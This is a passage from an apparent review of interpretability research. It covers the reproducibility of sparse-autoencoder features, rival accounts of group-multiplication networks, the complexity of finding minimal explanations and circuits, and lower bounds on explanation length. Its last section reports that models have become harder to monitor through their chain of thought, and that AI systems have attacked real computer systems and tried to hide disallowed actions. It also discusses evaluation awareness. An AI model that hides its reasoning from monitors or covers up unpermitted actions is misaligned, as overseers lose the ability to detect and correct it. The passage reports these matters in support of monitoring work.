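Some latents that appear in only one run are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic description was accurate. Its counterpart in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. A single run therefore misses features that a person could understand.

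Some of the disagreement comes from too little training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features matched. At 50 million tokens, 29% of features matched. They also prove that two runs will converge to the same features if they share an objective, have enough data, and reach the best solution, and if that solution is unique. Good reconstruction doesn't establish that a run has reached the best solution or that the solution is unique.

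Another part of the disagreement looks like the rotation problem. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable features mattered less, since removing four times as many of them as stable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

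Individual unstable features rarely recurred, but together they spanned much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that training with different seeds often produces different axes within a shared subspace. But that subspace's effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space's, so knowing that a feature lies in it does little to identify the feature.

Peng and colleagues found more stability than many researchers expected. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in an autoencoder with 4,096 features had a match in each of the five larger autoencoders. Their theory predicts this, because a larger autoencoder should keep the most common features and add rarer ones.

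They also compared autoencoders trained on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, compared with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15% for principal components. This is a serious disadvantage for descrambling, which relies on principal components. However, two directions can count as matching with a cosine of 0.7, which puts them about 45 degrees apart, and the results may not apply to the hidden layers of a chatbot. The evidence that common features are real units of a model is currently much stronger than the evidence for rare ones.

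### Whether an explanation has to be unique

An explanation may be useful even if others fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Paulo and Belrose similarly recommend treating the features from an autoencoder as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" instead of a complete list of what the model uses.

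This is a good answer when the rival explanations agree on everything the user cares about. The two interpretations of the small XOR example agree on all four inputs, so either one can be used to predict outputs. They disagree about what happens when someone changes unit 2, so anyone who wants to edit the network has to choose between them.

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter standard, under which an explanation must match the network's activations at every layer as well as its outputs. This standard would reject a circuit that produces the right outputs through activations that never occur in the full network. It would not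 decide between OR and a copy of the first input if both are interpretations of the same activations.

### Two accounts of group multiplication

A demanding test can help with rival explanations, as a case from mathematics shows. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, called permutations. Applying one permutation after another gives a permutation called their product. Researchers trained networks with one hidden layer to predict the product of any two permutations, then disagreed about how the networks did it. Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that a network turns each permutation into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that its units respond to cosets, which here are sets of permutations such as all those that move object 2 to position 4.

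Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure that connects the two. Picture five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, much like the corners of a tetrahedron in three dimensions. Each permutation x has an orthogonal matrix ρ(x) that moves these points among themselves. For a candidate answer z, one group of hidden units computes the score

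−Σ (b·ρ(z)b′) ReLU[b·ρ(x)a − a·ρ(y)b′],

where a is a fixed vector and the sum runs over all 25 pairs of points b and b′.

If the product of x and y moves b′ to b, the two terms inside ReLU are equal, so the unit stays at zero. If it doesn't, the unit may become active and lower the score of every candidate that does move b′ to b. Each unit handles one pair of points and lowers only the scores of wrong candidates, so the correct product ends up with the highest score.

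Both earlier accounts were partly right. The weights come from matrices, and the inputs that leave a unit at zero form cosets. But neither account specified how the units work together. The new account does, and it also explains why networks learn some sets of matrices more often than others of the same size. In this example, the favoured set needs 25 units, while another four-dimensional set needs 100.

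To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof of accuracy. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others in that network, and an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Whenever the lead is larger than this limit, the real network must be right. The better the explanation fits the weights, the more answers the program can guarantee.

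They trained 100 networks and compared this program with checking all 14,400 pairs of permutations directly.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| New explanation, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| New explanation, the 55 networks that appear to fit it | 91.7% | |
| Coset explanation | 0% | |

The new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and took about a third of the time. For many of the others, the guarantee was zero. Some of these networks lacked certain pairs of points, and in others the vector a varied from unit to unit. Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half of the networks, even though all 100 have both the matrix and the coset patterns.

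The zero for the coset explanation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu and colleagues had to make choices when turning an informal account into a program, and they concede that those choices may have been too pessimistic. The interventions that Stander and colleagues used to support the explanation were not decisive either. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the coset explanation could not describe, the effects were in the same direction.

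Two different explanations of a network might have equally good guarantees of accuracy, so proving that one is accurate does not make it unique. But such a proof requires the explanation to specify the weights closely enough to determine the output, which neither of the earlier explanations did.

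## How long an explanation must be and how hard it is to find

Méloux and colleagues could count the circuits in their XOR network because it was small enough for a computer to check them all. A larger network may have a good explanation that no one can find, or one that is too long for a person to read.

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. An algorithm counts as fast if doubling the size multiplies the work by no more than some fixed number. The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as it can with a completed sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would lead to fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

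### Putting neurons in order

Descrambling has a quick exact solution, but that solution mixes the neurons. Restricting P to reordering the neurons would keep them separate. Reordering them before or after φ gives the same result, so the same order would work for both W₁ and W₂.

If position k on the ring holds neuron π(k), the smoothness score becomes

Σ A(k, l) C(π(k), π(l)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of positions k and l. Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann studied sums of this form in 1957 as a way to decide where to put factories. One table gives the cost of moving goods between sites, another gives the amount of goods that moves between factories, and the task is to assign factories to sites as cheaply as possible. This is the quadratic assignment problem. In descrambling, the neurons are the factories and the positions on the ring are the sites.

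A simpler score adds up the squared differences between neighbouring neurons instead of the squared second derivatives. Each neuron has an activation vector, the list of its preactivations over all the training examples. The score is the sum of the squared distances between consecutive activation vectors on a round trip that visits every neuron once. Finding the order of neurons that minimises this sum is a travelling-salesman problem.

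Suppose four neurons have the activation vectors (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2), the corners of a square. A loop around the edges scores 4 × 4 = 16, and a loop that uses the diagonals scores 24. The best rotation scores 8, but it does so by blending the neurons. It can't score worse than the best order, because every reordering is an orthogonal matrix.

For 80 neurons there are about 4.5 × 10¹¹⁶ different round trips. The problem is hard because it contains another hard problem, not because it has so many candidates. There are infinitely many rotations too, and that alone doesn't make choosing among them hard.

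Imagine a host who wants to seat n guests at a round table so that everyone knows both neighbours. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that deciding whether this is possible is NP-hard. Now let each guest be a neuron. For each pair of guests who know each other, add a training example in which those two neurons have the value 1 and all the others have 0. If there are m such pairs, and q of them sit side by side, the score is

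4m − 2q.

The score can reach 4m − 2n only if every guest knows both neighbours. A fast method for finding the best order of neurons would therefore also solve every seating problem.

The same examples work for the second derivative if the guests come from two groups and know only people in the other group. That version of the seating problem is also NP-hard. With five or more guests, the score is 12m − 8q + 2r, where r counts the acquainted pairs who sit two places apart. It reaches 12m − 8n only for a perfect seating, in which the two groups alternate and r is zero. (Amey and colleagues used a Fourier version of the derivative, which this argument doesn't cover.)

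Ordering 80 neurons would be a small travelling-salesman problem, since solvers have found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of points. Quadratic assignment problems are usually much harder to solve exactly, but a good order might be almost as readable as the best one. The score of the best rotation gives a lower bound to compare that order's score with. The bigger worry is that no order may help, as with the four uncorrelated units earlier, whose score was the same in every order.

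### Small sets of inputs that settle a decision

Another kind of explanation picks out a few inputs that are enough to determine a decision. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, defined such sets using probability. The chosen inputs keep their actual values, and the rest are replaced with random bits. The set is δ-relevant if the decision then stays the same with probability at least δ.

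One example is a function that is true if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 0. For the input (1, 1, 1), x₁ and x₂ together guarantee the answer, whatever x₃ is. Keeping only x₁ and setting the others at random leaves the answer the same with a probability of 75%. A ReLU network can compute logical formulas like this one exactly. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Any hardness result for logical formulas therefore also applies to ReLU networks.

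Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k inputs exists is generally infeasible for any δ from ½ up to but not including 1. There can be many sets to consider, and checking even one can require counting how many settings of the remaining inputs leave the decision unchanged. Together, these difficulties make the problem complete for a class called NP^PP, which contains NP and is probably much larger.

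Their proof starts from a problem already known to be this hard. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the first k variables in a logical formula makes the formula true for most settings of the others. In an explanation, however, the inputs already have values, and the only choice is which values to keep. The proof therefore makes two copies of each of the k variables, one with the actual value 0 and the other with the actual value 1. Keeping the 0 copy amounts to setting the variable to 0, and keeping the 1 copy amounts to setting it to 1. Additional clauses make it useless to keep both.

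Instead of counting, one can check a set by trying 1,000 random settings of the remaining inputs, which usually gives the probability to within about 3 percentage points. This is too imprecise only when the true probability is very close to δ, and few users would care about those cases. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also study a version of the problem that ignores sets with probabilities between δ − γ and δ, for some chosen gap γ.

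Finding a small set is still hard in this version. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d¹⁻ᵅ of the smallest, where d is the number of inputs and α is any positive number. The best possible guarantee is therefore hardly better than the factor of d achieved by always returning all d inputs.

The Shapley values behind SHAP are also hard to compute exactly, but fast algorithms can approximate them in some cases. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that these values can reveal little about a model's behaviour near an input. A small relevant set provides a definite, checkable claim about the decision, but it is much harder to find.

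### One decision or a whole dataset

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) compares several versions of this problem. A sufficient reason is a set of features that determines a decision when held fixed. A contrastive reason is a set of features that can change the decision when varied. Both can be local, explaining one decision, or global, explaining the model's decisions in general.

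The probabilistic version of a global sufficient reason uses the average of the local probabilities over all inputs. This makes a surprising difference, for example with the function from the last section when all inputs are equally likely.

| Features held fixed | Probability of the same answer at (1, 1, 1) | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| x₁ | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| x₃ | 0.25 | 0.81 |
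| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0.63 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

Holding x₃ fixed at 1 lowers the local probability, because x₃ = 1 counts against the answer that x₁ and x₂ produce. The global average, however, never falls when another feature is held fixed. It equals the chance that two random inputs that agree on the chosen features get the same answer. Each extra feature splits the inputs into smaller groups, and on average the answers within a group are at least as alike as before.

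This property makes a simple search work. The search starts with all the features, goes through them once, and drops each one that isn't needed to keep the average above δ. A feature that was needed earlier will still be needed after others are dropped, so nothing more can be removed from the final set.

In the local case, the same search can keep more features than necessary. Suppose δ is 0.6 and the input is (1, 1, 1). Dropping x₁ from the full set lowers the probability to 0.5, so the search keeps x₁, and it keeps x₂ for the same reason. It then drops x₃ and stops at x₁ and x₂, although either alone would be enough. A second pass would fix this case, but in others the search can't drop any single feature even though it could drop several together.

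Bassan and colleagues build on earlier hardness results, including those of Barceló and colleagues and Arenas and colleagues, and add the global ones.

| Task | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient reason for one decision, with certainty | NP-hard | harder still (Σ₂ᴾ-hard) |
| Smallest contrastive reason for one decision, with certainty | fast | NP-hard |
| Probabilistic reason for one decision, with no unnecessary features | NP-hard | NP-hard |
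| Global probabilistic reason on a fixed dataset, with no unnecessary features | fast | fast |

They also show that, on a fixed dataset, a fast algorithm can find a global reason whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. For single decisions, they prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor, even under very simple assumptions.

The global search needs only the model's answers on the dataset, so it works for any model. But it averages over applicants, so it doesn't explain why a particular applicant was refused a loan. The result also depends heavily on the dataset. If no two applicants have exactly the same income, income alone counts as a perfect global reason, even if the model ignores it.

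### Finding circuits

The same difficulty arises for circuits inside the network. A researcher can test a circuit on a single input by setting all the other units to zero and checking whether the output stays the same. This test takes one run of the network and no counting, but finding the smallest circuit that passes it is still NP-hard.

A short construction shows why. Suppose an organiser wants to choose as few of a town's clubs as possible so that every resident belongs to at least one of them. This is the set cover problem, which also appears in Karp's 1972 paper. It can be turned into a network with a unit for each club in the first hidden layer and a unit for each resident in the second. A resident's unit is active if at least one of that resident's clubs is active, and the output is 1 only if every resident's unit is active. A circuit that keeps the output at 1 must contain every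 resident's unit and at least one club unit for each resident, so the smallest circuit contains the fewest clubs that cover all the residents.

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied such problems for feed-forward networks in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). They proved that many searches for circuits are intractable, and that several remain so even if an approximate answer is enough. Some less demanding searches are fast, such as finding a working circuit that contains at least one unit it can't do without. The whole network works and the empty one doesn't, so if a researcher removes units one by one in any fixed order, some removal must break the circuit. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a unit in about 20 tests for a network with a million units, though the circuit may still be far larger than necessary.

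### Hard problems and trained networks

If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem, but many cases may still be easy. The proofs use networks specially built to encode seating plans or club memberships, and training may rarely produce networks like these. The hardness results are consistent with the circuits of about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement. But nobody knows whether a much smaller circuit would have worked as well, and the results give a reason to expect that ruling one out would be difficult.

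Some evidence suggests that trained networks are less tangled than the worst case. Cammarata argues that the late layers of InceptionV1 looked tangled because flaws in its architecture overloaded them and because early interpretability tools were weak. If this is right, some of what looked like a fundamental obstacle was a fault in one generation of networks. Readable neurons would make each test of a circuit easier to understand but would not reduce the number of circuits.

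Worst cases matter more when someone wants an explanation to fail. A developer who wanted to hide the reason for a decision could build a hard case into a network, and success in explaining ordinary networks would then be weak evidence that this one could be explained.

### An explanation as part of a message

An explanation could be easy to find but still too long. In a sense, a network's code and weights already explain it completely, but Suzuki and Wang (2026) point out in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that this explanation is no use to a person. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter, while someone reading English nonstop at a typical 238 words per minute gets through about 4 billion bits in a year.

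One question is how much shorter a complete explanation could be. An explanation e is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute, to any desired accuracy, the probability Q(y|x) that the network gives output y for input x. Prose explanations rarely meet this standard because the program has to recover exact probabilities from the text.

The measure of an output's complexity here is Kolmogorov complexity, C(y|x), which is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million random bits almost always have a complexity of about a million, because they rarely contain a pattern that would allow a much shorter program. Changing the programming language changes C by at most a constant.

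The argument treats the explanation as part of a message. Suppose Alice wants to send y to Bob, who already has x. She first sends him the explanation, e, from which he can compute the probability the network assigns to each possible output. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each output, with lengths equal to these probabilities. Alice then sends enough binary digits to identify y's segment. Likelier outputs have longer segments, which take fewer digits to identify. An output with probability 1/1,024 takes about 10 digits. In general, if the network gives y probability Q(y|x), Alice sends about −log₂ Q(y|x) digits, which is the logarithm of what Suzuki and Wang call the perplexity. This number is small when the network predicts well.

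The explanation and the short name together let Bob reconstruct y, so with a fixed decoding program they form a program for y. Their total length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. Hence

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) − c.

Here |e| is the number of characters in the explanation and L is the largest number of bits per character, which is 7 for plain English text. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits needed to tell Bob where the explanation ends. The constant c doesn't depend on the network, the input or the output. Averaging both sides over inputs and their correct outputs gives the same inequality for a whole task.

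For example, suppose the correct output has a complexity of 10,000 bits, and the network gives it a probability of 1/1,024. If we ignore the constant, a completely faithful explanation needs at least 9,963 bits, or about 1,420 characters.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things can't all hold at once: a complex task, a network that performs well, an explanation short enough for a person to understand, and complete faithfulness. They call this a quadrilemma.

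### When the bound requires a long explanation

The shortest program for y is never much longer than y, because a program can always contain y and print it. So C(y|x) is at most the length of y plus a constant, which severely limits what the theorem can show. If the output is yes or no, the right-hand side is no more than a constant, and the theorem gives no minimum length.

The bound is still weak for longer outputs. The theorem never requires the explanation of a network's response to one prompt to be much longer than the response. A 500-word answer has about 2,800 characters, and anyone who can read the answer can read an explanation of that length. English is also compressible, which lowers the limit further.

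A long and complex output is not enough either, as these cases show. The figures leave out constants and logarithmic terms.

| Correct output | Complexity | Lowest average log-perplexity | Minimum explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same 1,000 random bits every time | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 bits |
| 1,000 new coin tosses every time | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| the first 1,000 binary digits of π | 0 | 0 | none |

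A network that always produces the same random string must have memorised it, so a faithful explanation has to contain the string too. A sequence of coin tosses is just as complex, but "every sequence is equally likely" fully explains a perfect simulator of coin tosses. The theorem implies a long explanation only when the input nearly determines the correct output and no short rule produces it. Much of a language model's factual knowledge may meet both conditions.

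The theorem is much stronger for explanations of a whole network than for explanations of single decisions, because it can be applied to many images at once. Let x be a list of a million images and y the list of their yes-or-no labels, which can have a complexity of up to a million bits. An explanation that covers the classifier on every image also covers this list. Suppose the shortest program that produces the labels from the images has 100,000 bits, and the classifier's log-perplexity adds up to 20,000 bits over the list. A completely faithful explanation of the classifier then needs nearly 80,000 bits, or about 2,000 words of plain text.

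These figures are invented, and nobody can calculate the real ones because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding a short program shows that C is small, but C may still be small if nobody finds one. Suzuki and Wang accept that the high complexity of real tasks is a hypothesis. Their main support is that programs wrote text poorly until very large models arrived.

Length is also a weaker guide to understanding than the quadrilemma suggests. An untrained network's code and random seed are a very short, completely faithful explanation of it, but they don't help anyone predict what it will do. The theory also doesn't count running time, so a short explanation might take centuries to use. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on running time for future work. A long explanation might still be useful if it has a good index, just as people use encyclopaedias and legal codes they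 could never memorise by looking up the part they need.

### Including the hidden layers

Suzuki and Wang note that the theorem also covers explanations of a network's internal workings, since the same inequality applies when the internal activations are added to the output y. This removes the low ceiling for short answers. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so at 16 bits each, their activations for a single token take up about 7.3 million bits, even if the final answer is only "yes".

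A higher ceiling doesn't guarantee a higher minimum, because the activations may have a short description of their own. The bound also changes meaning. A task determines the correct answers but usually not the correct activations, so the natural standard is the network's own behaviour. A deterministic network gives its actual activations a probability of 1, so the log-perplexity is zero. The bound then becomes the claim that an explanation that reproduces every activation must be at least about as long as the shortest program that computes them. This is nearly a restatement, because such an explanation, together with the program that reads it, is already a program for the activations.

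Complete faithfulness in this sense also covers details that don't affect what the network does. The order of 80 hidden units can take up to 395 bits to specify, although every order gives the same outputs. Rotating a transformer's residual stream by a random matrix could add far more bits. An explanation that omits these details is less faithful to the numbers inside the network but loses no information about what the network does. Removing an arbitrary order was one of the original aims of descrambling.

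### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Rao proved that an explanation much simpler than the network must disagree with it on some inputs, a result known as the Complexity Gap Theorem. The theorem compares the explanation with the network instead of with the task. The proof is that if the explanation and the network agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for one would also be the shortest program for the other.

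This applies to a yes-or-no classifier without the need to group questions, and it requires no assumption about how well the network performs. But it doesn't show whether the network had to be complicated. A needlessly complicated network could be replaced by a simpler one that performs equally well. Suzuki and Wang's inequality rules out such a replacement when the task is complex enough, because every network that performs well then needs a long explanation.

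Neither theorem limits how good an incomplete explanation can be. In Rao's theorem, the disagreement could involve one input in a trillion or half of all inputs. Suzuki and Wang consider only complete faithfulness and leave measures of partial faithfulness for later work.

### Explaining only part of a network

Suzuki and Wang recommend that researchers give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a network's behaviour that matter for its use. They add that people who can accept a less accurate model could use a simpler one and explain it completely.

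The low ceiling for short outputs favours partial explanations. Suppose a company only needs to know whether a model's reply to a given prompt will contain computer code. That is a yes-or-no output, so the theorem sets no minimum length for explaining it, even if the full reply is long and complex. An explanation that covers every possible prompt may still need to be long.

Giving up a little accuracy can also make an explanation much shorter. In one of Suzuki and Wang's constructions, the true probabilities differ from a simple formula for only two possible outputs, and only by a tiny amount. One of those outputs is so complex that any exact description of the probabilities has to be extremely long, but the simple formula still predicts almost perfectly.

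The two outputs left out may be the ones that matter. If a model behaves well except in response to one rare phrase, a short explanation can omit that phrase and still be very accurate. A partial explanation therefore needs a stated scope and a test within that scope. For example, Arora and colleagues tested four types of sentence, so their results support a claim about grammar in those sentences but not about anything else the model does.

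Two large interpretability teams have already moved away from complete explanation for practical reasons. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that over the past year the team has given more weight to research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and has started to study models at other levels of abstraction.

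The team wants monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, partly because researchers can learn less from what models write. Safety teams have relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

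Another reason is the need to investigate incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was representing internally when it acted and what in its situation led to the action. They also want to predict how training will affect later models. A complete account of the network might answer all these questions, but investigators need answers now, and each question concerns only part of what the model does.

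Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes the team's move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work on specific safety problems, with experiments to measure progress. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) illustrates the approach with Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers wanted to control this in a Claude Sonnet model, and simple activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's activations, worked better than more complex methods. Researchers can test whether a vector has the desired effect without explaining the rest of the network.
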